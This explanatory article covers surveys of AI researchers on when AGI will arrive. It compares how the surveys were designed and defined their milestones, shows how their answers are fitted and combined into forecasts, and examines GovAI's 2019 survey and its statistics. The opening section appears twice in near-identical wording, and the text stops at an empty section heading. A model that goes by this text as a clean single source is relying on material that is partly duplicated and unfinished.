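# Independent surveys of AI researchers on when and how AGI will arrive

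## What the surveys ask and how answers become forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. There is no settled test for it and no proven way to predict when it will arrive, so academics have surveyed AI researchers since at least 2009. An organizer writes to a few hundred or a few thousand researchers, asks each for a year or a probability, and summarizes the answers as a forecast such as "a 50% chance by 2060". The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The paper on its first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the series. Other groups have run independent surveys with different respondents and wording, and sometimes a quite different question.

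The surveys ask AI researchers because they know the technology. However, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the main series, that respondents may lack general forecasting skill despite their expertise in AI research. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), adds that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, so it is hard to tell whether an expert's "50%" should be treated as a 50% chance. People who are optimistic about AI may also be overrepresented among those surveyed.

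### Who asked whom

Three of the independent surveys asked for dates. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, asked researchers and laypeople the same questions in 2017. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people attending three AI conferences in 2018. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed machine learning authors in 2019 and published their forecasts as *Forecasting AI Progress*. GovAI also re-surveyed people who had answered the main series in 2016, so it had both a panel sample (people questioned twice) and a cross-sectional sample (people it questioned once).

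The rest are closer to opinion polls. Oren Etzioni polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, in 2016. Julian Michael and colleagues polled researchers in natural language processing in 2022. The AAAI published its own poll in March 2025, with 475 respondents according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026).

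| Survey | Year | Who was asked, and how many answered | What it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni | 2016 | AAAI fellows; 80 of 193 | When superintelligence will arrive, with "never" as one option |
| Walsh | 2017 | About 300 AI and robotics experts and about 550 laypeople | When machines will be able to do most professions |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | Attendees at three AI conferences; a sample in the low hundreds | When AI will be able to take over given shares of human work |
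| GovAI | 2019 | Authors at two machine learning conferences, about 500 of whom answered some part; also 2016 respondents | When machines will do over 90% of economically relevant tasks |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | Language-processing researchers; 480 | Agree or disagree with statements, some on scaling and AGI |
| AAAI | 2025 | AI researchers; 475 | How likely current approaches are to reach AGI if scaled up |
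| Expert Survey on Progress in AI (for comparison) | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues; 2,778 of about 20,000 in 2023 | When machines will do every task, and every job |

A survey's sampling frame is the list or place from which it draws the people it invites, and these frames differ a good deal. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to every author from six publication venues whose contact details it could find, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paid people to take part. About 15% of those invited took part. A survey of conference attendees has no comparable list and gets responses from whoever came to the conference and was willing to stop.

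The last column of the table matters most. Some of these questions are about when AGI will come, some about whether it will come at all, and some about the route, above all whether scaling will lead to AGI. Scaling means improving AI with more computing power, data and larger models, without a basically new method. An answer about the route gives little evidence about the date. A researcher can be sure that scaling will fail and still expect AGI in 2035, because they expect somebody to find a better method by then. Another can think scaling would eventually work but expect shortages of chips and electricity to delay AGI until 2080.

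A question about when AGI will arrive often makes it hard to tell whether respondents think it will arrive at all. Respondents in the main series who forecast the all-tasks milestone are asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their dates exclude the chance that a war or a collapse stops research. Respondents who doubt that the milestone is possible also have no natural way to say so when the form asks for the year by which it is 90% likely. Some will enter a very large number, while others presumably enter something that looks reasonable.

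### What counts as having arrived

The milestone in the main series is high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. GovAI's 2019 survey instead used human-level machine intelligence, which is reached when machines collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them.

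An older definition sets a lower bar. Müller and Bostrom (2025), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey run in 2012 and 2013 and reposted last year, asked about machines able to do most professions as well as a typical person or better. Walsh reused that wording. The 2018 attendee survey set a still lower bar for what it called transformative AI, which only has to replace humans in at least half of economically useful work. The AAAI poll asked about AGI and let respondents decide what the term meant.

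Suppose machines outperform people at all office work and nearly all manual work, but no robot can mend a leaking pipe behind the wall of an old house. Then high-level machine intelligence has not arrived, because a single task is enough to block it. GovAI's milestone has arrived if such tasks make up less than a tenth of all economically relevant tasks. Müller and Bostrom's milestone has also arrived, because plumbing is only one profession among hundreds.

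If the robot were only as skilled as an average plumber, and machines were at about that level in most other trades, they would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, which requires only that machines work "as well as" humans. They would not meet GovAI's, which requires machines to beat the median paid worker. If the robot were better than any plumber alive but cost ten times as much to hire, it would meet GovAI's definition, which has no condition on price. It would not count as high-level machine intelligence, which must also be cheaper than human workers.

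When a survey leaves AGI undefined, each respondent has to choose a definition. One may count only thinking ability, while another may also require physical skills such as plumbing. Two people who expect the same future can then give opposite answers. The wording of a definition can also change the dates people forecast. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that the organizers tightened the definition partly because they worried that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance.

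### Two ways to ask for a date

A fixed-probabilities question asks how many years it will take for an event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. A fixed-years question asks how likely the event is within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, the respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. On average, the two formats produce incompatible answers, although a person with one consistent view should give compatible ones. In the 2023 round of the main series, the 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away under fixed probabilities and 34 years away under fixed years. The organizers therefore give each format to a random half of respondents and combine the results.

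Combining the answers takes some work because half the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities, often for years that nobody in the first half mentioned. The usual solution is to turn each person's three points into a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that the event will have happened by any future year, including years not covered by that person's answers.

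The main series uses the gamma distribution for this. It is a smooth curve that starts at zero today, climbs, and levels off toward 100%. Two numbers fix its form, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, with the probability density at *t* years from now proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*). Say a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 50. Writing F(*t*) for the height of the curve at year *t*, the computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

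(F(10) − 0.10)² + (F(25) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)²

In this example, a curve with a shape of about 2.9 and a scale of about 9.7 years comes within half a percentage point of all three answers. The curve also gives probabilities the respondent never stated, such as about 22% within 15 years.

That respondent's answers happened to fit the curve well, but a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass exactly through three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined answers that don't fit. Minimizing the sum of squares tends to match two points closely and miss the third. One respondent, for example, had put the chance at 90% after 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. However, the combined forecast hardly changed when he tried a different measure of error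 or more flexible curves that pass through all three points. The poor fits are therefore a good reason to distrust any single person's curve, but only weak evidence against the group's forecast.

The gamma curve also always approaches 100%, which seems to me more troubling for the question of whether AGI will come. No gamma curve can represent the view of a respondent who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines never reach AGI.

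## What the surveys ask and how answers become forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. There is no settled test for it and no proven way to predict when it will arrive, so since at least 2009 academics have surveyed people who work on AI. An organizer writes to a few hundred or a few thousand researchers, asks each for a year or a probability, and summarizes the answers in a forecast such as "a 50% chance by 2060". The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The paper on its first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the series. Other groups have run independent surveys with different respondents and wording, and sometimes a quite different question.

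Surveys ask AI researchers for forecasts because they know the technology. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the main series, that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), adds that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, so it is hard to tell how far to trust an expert's "50%". Surveys may also reach too many people who are optimistic about the field.

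### Who asked whom

Three of the independent surveys asked for dates. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, surveyed researchers and laypeople in 2017. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed machine learning authors in 2019 and published their forecasts as *Forecasting AI Progress*. GovAI questioned a panel sample of people who had also answered the main series in 2016, and a cross-sectional sample of people it questioned only once.

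The other surveys are closer to opinion polls. Oren Etzioni polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, in 2016. Julian Michael and colleagues polled researchers in natural language processing in 2022. The AAAI's own poll followed in March 2025, with 475 respondents according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026).

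| Survey | Year | Whom it asked, and how many answered | What it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni | 2016 | AAAI fellows; 80 of 193 | When superintelligence will arrive, with "never" as one option |
| Walsh | 2017 | About 300 AI and robotics experts and about 550 laypeople | When machines will be able to do most professions |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | Attendees at three AI conferences; a sample in the low hundreds | When AI will be able to take over given shares of human work |
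| GovAI | 2019 | Authors at two machine learning conferences, about 500 of whom answered some part; also 2016 respondents | When machines will do over 90% of economically relevant tasks |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | Language-processing researchers; 480 | Agree or disagree with statements, some on scaling and AGI |
| AAAI | 2025 | AI researchers; 475 | How likely current approaches are to reach AGI if scaled up |
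| Expert Survey on Progress in AI (for comparison) | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues; 2,778 of about 20,000 in 2023 | When machines will be able to do every task, and every job |

A survey's sampling frame is the list or place from which it draws the people it invites, and these frames differ considerably. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find contact details for from six publication venues, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paid participants. About 15% of those invited took part. A survey of conference attendees has no comparable list and includes only people who came to the conference and were willing to stop.

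The last column of the table matters most. Some of these questions are about when AGI will come, some about whether it will come at all, and some about the route, especially whether scaling will get there. Scaling means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models, without a fundamentally new method. An answer about the route gives little evidence about the date. A researcher can be sure that scaling will fail and still expect AGI in 2035, because they expect someone to find a better method by then. Another can think that scaling would eventually work but expect shortages of chips and electricity to delay AGI until 2080.

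Timing and possibility are harder to separate. Respondents in the main series who forecast the all-tasks milestone are told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their dates leave out whatever chance they give to a war or collapse that stops research. A respondent who doubts that the milestone is possible also has no natural way to say so when the form asks for the year by which it is 90% likely. Some will enter a very large number, while others presumably enter one that looks reasonable.

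### What counts as having arrived

The main series defines its milestone, high-level machine intelligence, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge feasibility, not adoption. GovAI's 2019 survey instead used human-level machine intelligence, which it defined as the point when machines collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them.

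An older wording sets a lower threshold. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked about machines able to do most professions as well as a typical person or better. Walsh reused that wording. The 2018 attendee survey used its own term, transformative AI, for AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. The AAAI poll asked about AGI and left respondents to decide what the term meant.

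If machines outdid people at all office work and nearly all manual work, but no robot could mend a leaking pipe behind the wall of an old house, high-level machine intelligence would not have arrived, because a single task is enough to rule it out. GovAI's milestone would have arrived, provided that the work robots still couldn't do made up less than a tenth of economically relevant tasks. Müller and Bostrom's would have arrived too, because plumbing is one profession among hundreds.

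If the robot is only as skilled as an average plumber, and machines are at about that level in most other trades, they meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, which requires only that machines work "as well as" humans. They don't meet GovAI's, which requires machines to beat the median paid worker. If the robot is instead better than any human plumber but costs ten times as much to hire, it meets GovAI's definition, which has no condition on price. It doesn't meet the definition of high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

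If a survey leaves AGI undefined, each respondent must decide what it includes. One may take "general intelligence" to mean thinking ability alone, while another may require a machine to also do physical work such as plumbing. Two people who expect exactly the same future can then give opposite answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), part of the main survey series, describes a similar worry. Its organizers changed the definition partly because they feared that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance.

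### From three answers to a curve

In a fixed-probabilities question, respondents estimate how many years it will take for an event to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. In a fixed-years question, they estimate how likely the event is within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The two formats produce incompatible answers, even though both yield three pairs of a year and a probability. In the 2023 round of the main series, the 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away under fixed probabilities and 34 years away under fixed years. The organizers give each format to a random half of respondents and combine the results.

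Combining the answers takes some work because half the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities. Analysts usually turn each person's three points into a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that the event will have happened by each future year. They can then read off any respondent's probability for any year.

The main series uses the gamma distribution for this. Its cumulative curve starts at zero today, climbs, and levels off toward 100%. Two numbers fix its form, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, with the probability density at *t* years from now proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*). Say a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 50. Writing F(*t*) for the height of the cumulative curve at year *t*, the computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

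(F(10) − 0.10)² + (F(25) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)²

Here, a curve with a shape of about 2.9 and a scale of about 9.7 years matches all three answers to within half a percentage point. It also gives probabilities that the respondent never stated, such as a chance of about 22% within 15 years.

That respondent's answers fit the curve well, but others' may not, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but not, in general, through three. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines this problem and reports that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. In the bad cases, the curve matches two points closely and nearly ignores the third. One respondent had put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which removed almost all of that person's doubt. Yet the combined forecast hardly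 moved when Adamczewski switched to a different measure of error, and then to more flexible curves that pass through all three points. The bad fits are therefore a good reason not to trust any single person's curve, but only a weak reason to distrust the combined forecast.

A gamma curve also always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view of a respondent who thinks there is, for example, a 30% chance that machines never reach AGI.

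### From many curves to one date

The analyst still has to merge the curves, and the choice of method can shift the forecast by decades. Here are the probabilities that three invented respondents give for reaching the milestone by four future dates.

| | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 60 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 50% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Respondent B | 4% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
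| Respondent C | 0% | 15% | 40% | 65% |
| Average of the three | 18% | 45% | 63% | 85% |
| Median of the three | 4% | 25% | 50% | 90% |

The most quoted figure is usually the 50% year, the year by which the group as a whole gives the event an even chance. This group reaches it in 60 years if we take the median, and in about 38 if we average the probabilities and draw a straight line between the columns. The difference is due entirely to A, whose near certainty by year 30 raises the average by more than 30 points, while the median reflects only that one of the three people expects the event early. By year 100, C's doubts pull the average below the median.

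Adamczewski found the same crossing in the real 2023 data for each of the six milestones he plotted. The median starts below the average and later overtakes it. Respondents' probabilities that all jobs would be automated by 2080 and by 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, and an average that falls between two such clusters matches almost no one's view.

Averaging the years themselves is worse still, because a few enormous answers can dominate the mean. In 2023, respondents to the fixed-probabilities question on all jobs gave a mean of about 784,000 years for the 50% point, while the median was 70. Nobody reports the mean year for this reason. Grace and colleagues average the probabilities, while Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

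The 2016 survey yields different forecasts depending on how its answers are processed. For the all-tasks milestone, AI Impacts reports a median answer corresponding to 2057, using only respondents who got the fixed-probabilities format. Grace and colleagues, who combine both formats, put the 50% year at 2061. GovAI's *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2058 for the same survey. A gap of three or four years between two surveys may therefore reflect only differences in processing, with no change of opinion.

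### The main series as a yardstick

The forecast year for a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. For all jobs, termed "full automation of labor" in the surveys, it moved from 2136 to 2116. The all-tasks forecast was still 2060 in the 2022 survey, so nearly all of its shift happened between 2022 and 2023.

Respondents put the automation of all jobs about 70 years after the automation of all tasks, which is odd because jobs consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job as well, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. Before answering the jobs question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation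 that would be among the last. Dwelling on hard cases may have made them more cautious.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Individual answers varied widely. For 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. Readers see little of this. Of seven papers Adamczewski found that quoted either result, six gave only the earlier forecast, the one for tasks.

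The 2023 figures appear to be the latest published in the series, and they record what researchers thought less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. Katja Grace, who leads the series, ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts still listed the results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025, and the April 2026 review of AGI forecasting still relied on the 2023 survey's date of 2047.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives more recent results, from April and May 2026, but its panel mixes AI scientists with economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Researchers could hold that view about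 what ought to happen while expecting almost any arrival date for AGI.

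## GovAI's 2019 survey of machine learning authors

GovAI's survey is the independent survey most similar to the main series. GovAI invited authors from the same two conferences the main series used in 2016, asked for dates in the same two formats, and fitted the same kind of curve to the answers. The biggest difference was that GovAI asked about an easier milestone, human-level machine intelligence. Taken together, the respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

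Most respondents answered in September and October 2019 and the rest in March 2020, before OpenAI released GPT-3 and well before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* did not come out until June 2022, so its results looked newer than they were. GovAI led another survey in 2024, which a later section covers.

### Who was invited and who answered

GovAI emailed all 2,652 people who had published at the 2018 meetings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) or the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), two of the field's most prestigious venues. The survey ran from September 16 to October 13, 2019. A technical error left questions out of some questionnaires, so GovAI sent a corrected version the following March. Besides forecasts, the questionnaire covered ethics, governance and migration. Respondents took a median of 17 minutes to complete it, and one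 in ten won a $250 gift card in a lottery, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), another paper based on the same answers.

GovAI counted 524 responses, or 20% of those invited, but could use only 296 of them (about 11% of those invited) for forecasts. Of the other 228 respondents, 214 left the optional forecasting questions blank, 12 gave contradictory answers, such as a lower chance within 20 years than within 10, and two entered text instead of numbers. Among the 296 usable responses, 289 included a forecast for human-level machine intelligence.

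The main concern is the 214 people who left the questions blank. Some probably ran out of patience, and some may have received the faulty questionnaire. Others may have skipped the questions because they thought nobody could answer them, or that machines would never reach human level. If many skeptics skipped them, 2060 is too early as a summary of what the field believed.

To find out whether respondents were typical, GovAI looked up public information about them and about a random sample of 446 people who had not responded.

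| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Working in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Enrolled in a PhD program | 33% | 20% |
| Male | 91% | 89% |
| First degree from Asia | 39% | 43% |
| First degree from North America | 27% | 25% |

The h-index measures a researcher's publications and citations. Someone with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each. Respondents were on average more junior than non-respondents, and a larger share of them worked at universities. The other differences in the table, in gender and region, were small. GovAI's researchers reported seeing no "concerning levels of response bias".

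That conclusion is reasonable for the 524, but the check compared people who answered any part of the survey with people who answered none. It doesn't show whether the 296 who gave forecasts resembled the 214 who skipped them. It also covers only facts that appear on a CV. Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), which charts the results of three expert surveys including this one, points out that nobody knows what non-respondents to such surveys believe about AI.

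The respondents were also concentrated in a few countries. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), a paper on migration that uses the same survey answers, counts 209 who lived in the United States, 54 in the United Kingdom and only 21 in China. The country of residence was unknown for 72.

The response rate is slightly uncertain. Both companion papers report 3,030 invitations and a 17% response rate because they include people GovAI contacted again after the 2016 survey, yet they give the same total of 524 responses. If that total includes the returning respondents, the rate among the 2018 authors was also closer to 17% than 20%.

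### A fixed target

GovAI's questionnaire defined two parts of the milestone more precisely. Machines had to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks, defined as those listed in O*NET, a large database of the tasks that make up current occupations. The standard for comparison was the median paid worker in 2019. Respondents could ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans.

These details tie the milestone to work as it was in 2019. If accountants with AI tools work twice as fast in 2040 as they did in 2019, machines would still have to beat only the accountants of 2019. New kinds of work that appear in the meantime don't count, because O*NET listed only the tasks of existing jobs. The milestone also counts tasks rather than hours or wages, so machines could reach it while a large share of the workforce still worked on the remaining tenth of tasks.

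Unlike the main series, GovAI's 2019 survey did not ask new respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A careful respondent would therefore have allowed for the chance that a war or an economic collapse stops AI research, which would push the forecast later. It is hard to know how many respondents considered this.

GovAI randomly assigned 139 of the 289 respondents to the fixed-probabilities question and the other 150 to the fixed-years question, which used periods of 10, 20 and 50 years. The next section covers their forecasts for narrower milestones, such as an AI-written bestseller.

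### The combined forecast

The combined curve reaches 10% in 2034, 50% in 2060 and 90% in 2107. It rises slowly at first, then by about eight percentage points every five years through the 2040s and 2050s.

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that human-level machine intelligence has arrived | 1% | 5% | 18% | 34% | 50% | 63% | 73% |

To get this curve, GovAI fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, then drew the curve defined by the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter. GovAI calls this the median parameters method. For comparison, it also used the mean probabilities method, which averages the heights of the individual curves in each year, as the 2016 survey had done. The third method, LOESS, draws a smooth line directly through all the raw answers, relying mainly on nearby points at each position,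 so it doesn't assume a particular shape.

An invented example with three respondents shows how the first two methods can differ.

| | Shape *k* | Scale *θ* | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 4 | 5 | 9 | 18 | 33 |
| Respondent B | 2 | 20 | 11 | 34 | 78 |
| Respondent C | 3 | 40 | 44 | 107 | 213 |
| Median parameters | 3 | 20 | 22 | 53 | 106 |
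| Mean probabilities | | | 11 | 35 | 146 |

The median parameters curve combines C's shape with B's scale, so it matches no individual's forecast. It is also much steeper than the average of the three curves, rising from 10% to 90% in 84 years rather than 135. It looks like the forecast of one person with middling views and leaves out most of the disagreement between people, whereas an average of probabilities reflects the whole range of opinion.

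In GovAI's real data, the 50% year stayed close to 2060 under all three methods, which is reassuring because it could have moved a lot, as it does in the example. The median parameters curve was steeper than the other two. If two curves cross near 50%, the steeper one must be lower before that point and higher after it. The 5% for 2030 is therefore best read as the low end of what these answers support about how likely researchers thought an early arrival was.

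GovAI also departed from its preregistered plan, which specified mean probabilities. The researchers say they switched to median parameters because earlier studies had found them more accurate and because a few extreme answers affect them less. They report results using both methods, and the 50% year hardly differs, so there is little reason to suspect that they chose the method for its result.

They also warn that some respondents may not have shared the gamma curve's assumption that the milestone will eventually arrive. They suspect this assumption partly explains why their curve is so steep, and they advise caution about its far end. The mean probabilities method has the same problem because it starts from the same fitted curves, while LOESS avoids it.

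The problem is worst for the 90% year. Respondents given the fixed-years question made no estimates for dates after 2069, 50 years from the survey, so everything later in their curves comes from the formula. Someone who answered 5%, 15% and 40%, but privately thought the chance would never rise above 60%, would still get a curve that passes 90% and approaches 100%. The 90% year, 2107, therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve. The 50% year is less affected, because for many respondents it falls within the range they were asked about. But if enough people put the chance of "never" at 30% or 40%, a combined curve that reflected this would reach 50% later than 2060.

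Other sources give different figures for this survey. Our World in Data gives 2035, 2060 and 2105 for the 10%, 50% and 90% points, apparently the same results rounded to the nearest five years. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list its editors have since updated, gives 2039, 2059 and 2119 and attributes them to 296 respondents. The editors seem to have copied the wrong row, because those three years exactly match the median answers of 27 people whom GovAI was surveying for the second time and had asked about the harder milestone of the main series.

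### How question format changed the date

The method of combining answers barely moved the 50% year, but the format of the question moved it by about two decades. The 50% year was 2050 for respondents asked the fixed-probabilities question and 2070 for those asked the fixed-years question, according to Our World in Data, which got its figures from Charlie Giattino, a co-author of the survey paper. GovAI assigned the formats at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

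The main series shows the same pattern. In its 2016 round, the two formats gave roughly 2054 and 2068. The 2060 figure therefore combines the answers of two groups who read the same definition but gave quite different dates. GovAI's researchers do not settle why the formats produce different answers or which produces better forecasts. If the fixed-probabilities format is better, 2050 is the best single summary of this survey.

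GovAI also tested whether respondents' characteristics were associated with earlier or later forecasts. It used linear regression, which estimates how the forecast varies with one factor while holding the others constant. The first of three models included gender, years since the first degree, and the region where the respondent had studied for it. The second included citations, type of employment (academic or other), conference, and familiarity with AI safety. The third combined these factors and added the question format and the respondent's view of how AI would affect humanity. In each model, the outcome was the logarithm of the time until the respondent's 50% point.

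*Forecasting AI Progress* reports that people with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than people with one from North America, and that the fixed-probabilities question led to timelines 57% shorter than the fixed-years question.

Both percentages are too large. The researchers appear to have read the regression coefficients directly as percentages, which works only for small numbers. The coefficient for question format was −0.570 on a logarithmic scale, so the fixed-probabilities format multiplies the number of years by e^(−0.570), or about 0.57. That makes timelines 43% shorter, not 57%. The dates for the two formats support the smaller figure. Measured from 2019, 2050 is 31 years away and 2070 is 51, so the earlier date is 39% closer. A 57% cut would have put it at about 2041.

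The next table converts some of the full model's coefficients in the same way. The last column gives the 95% range, which shows how precisely the survey measured each effect.

| Factor | Coefficient | Effect on years until the 50% point | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities question, compared with fixed-years | −0.570 | 43% shorter | 61% to 17% shorter |
| First degree from Asia, compared with North America | −0.495 | 39% shorter | 61% to 4% shorter |
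| First degree from Europe, compared with North America | −0.160 | 15% shorter | 49% shorter to 43% longer |
| Female or other gender, compared with male | −0.373 | 31% shorter | 61% shorter to 22% longer |
| Academic workplace | 0.176 | 19% longer | 16% shorter to 69% longer |

The researchers write that only question format was a significant predictor in this full model, but in their table they also mark study in Asia as significant at the usual 5% level. A significant effect is one so large that chance alone would rarely produce it. The evidence for Asia is clearly weaker, because the true effect could be close to zero.

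They also ask anyone who cites these regressions to mention that no result would survive a Holm correction. When researchers test many factors at once, a few will look significant by chance. The Holm correction compensates by requiring a lower p-value, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were really none. With the 16 factors in the full model, the strongest result would need a p-value of about 0.003 or less. The p-value for question format works out at about 0.004, just above that threshold, and the one for study in Asia is about 0.03, well above it.

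Still, the format effect is very probably real. GovAI assigned the formats at random, and other surveys found the same effect. A correction for testing many possible explanations matters less for an effect that the researchers had good reason to expect.

The finding about Asia also has a precedent. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round of the main series, Asian respondents expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and North Americans in 74. The second survey strengthens the evidence for this pattern, but its meaning is unclear. GovAI used the place of a person's first degree as a stand-in for nationality, which earlier research found can be wrong in up to 20% of cases. And while 39% of respondents had a first degree from Asia, only 12% worked there. Most of the Asian-educated respondents must have been working in North America or Europe,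 so the result can't be read as a forecast by researchers in Asian laboratories.

Citation counts and type of workplace did not significantly predict the forecast, which makes it less worrying that the survey had too many academics and junior researchers. Even if the 19% for academics reflects a real effect, their overrepresentation would shift the 50% year by only a year or two. Familiarity with AI safety also made no clear difference, and people who expected good effects from human-level machine intelligence did not expect it noticeably sooner or later than people who feared it. Only 25 women gave forecasts, too few for the survey to have much chance of detecting a difference by gender.

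### Expected effects on humanity

GovAI asked respondents to assume that the milestone would be reached at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. This question has 373 answers, because more people were willing to judge the consequences than to name a date, and because GovAI included the people it was interviewing for the second time. Those people judged the main series' milestone instead, but the different wording had no significant effect on the answers. The table gives the median probability for each effect, alongside the 2016 answers.

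| Long-run effect | 2019 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 27% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 2% | 5% |

The 2019 column adds up to only 75% because GovAI took each median separately. The expected effect was 0.59 on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good), about midway between neutral and "on balance good". It was 0.52 in 2016, and the change was not statistically significant.

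Respondents disagreed considerably about the probability of an extremely bad outcome. The median was 2%, but the mean was 7%. Half the respondents answered 2% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 12%. At the optimistic end, 11% of respondents put all their probability on the two good outcomes. GovAI's researchers suggest that this may be overconfidence, which seems fair given that most respondents thought the technology was decades away.

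The 2% covers any "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction given only as an example, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that AI causes extinction. Respondents were also told to assume that the milestone would be reached, so their answers leave out any chance that it never is.

Zhang and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought AI safety should have a higher priority than it did, up from 47% in 2016, although the definition of safety had changed in between. The 2019 definition included making AI systems more robust and trustworthy in general, so a researcher can hold this view and still think extinction very unlikely. Among the same respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it, and 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons.

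The migration questions led to two publications. *Skilled and Mobile* reports that 58% of respondents living outside the United States saw a greater than 25% chance of moving there within three years, and that 69% of those already there called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to AI research. An earlier policy report, *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), has much the same findings. It gives the year of the ICML conference as 2019, probably by mistake, while the other papers give 2018.

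All four publications report results from a single round of one survey. Each gives the number of respondents as 524, which is the total for the whole questionnaire, but the 2060 forecast is based on answers from 289 people.

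## How researchers' forecasts changed between 2016 and 2019

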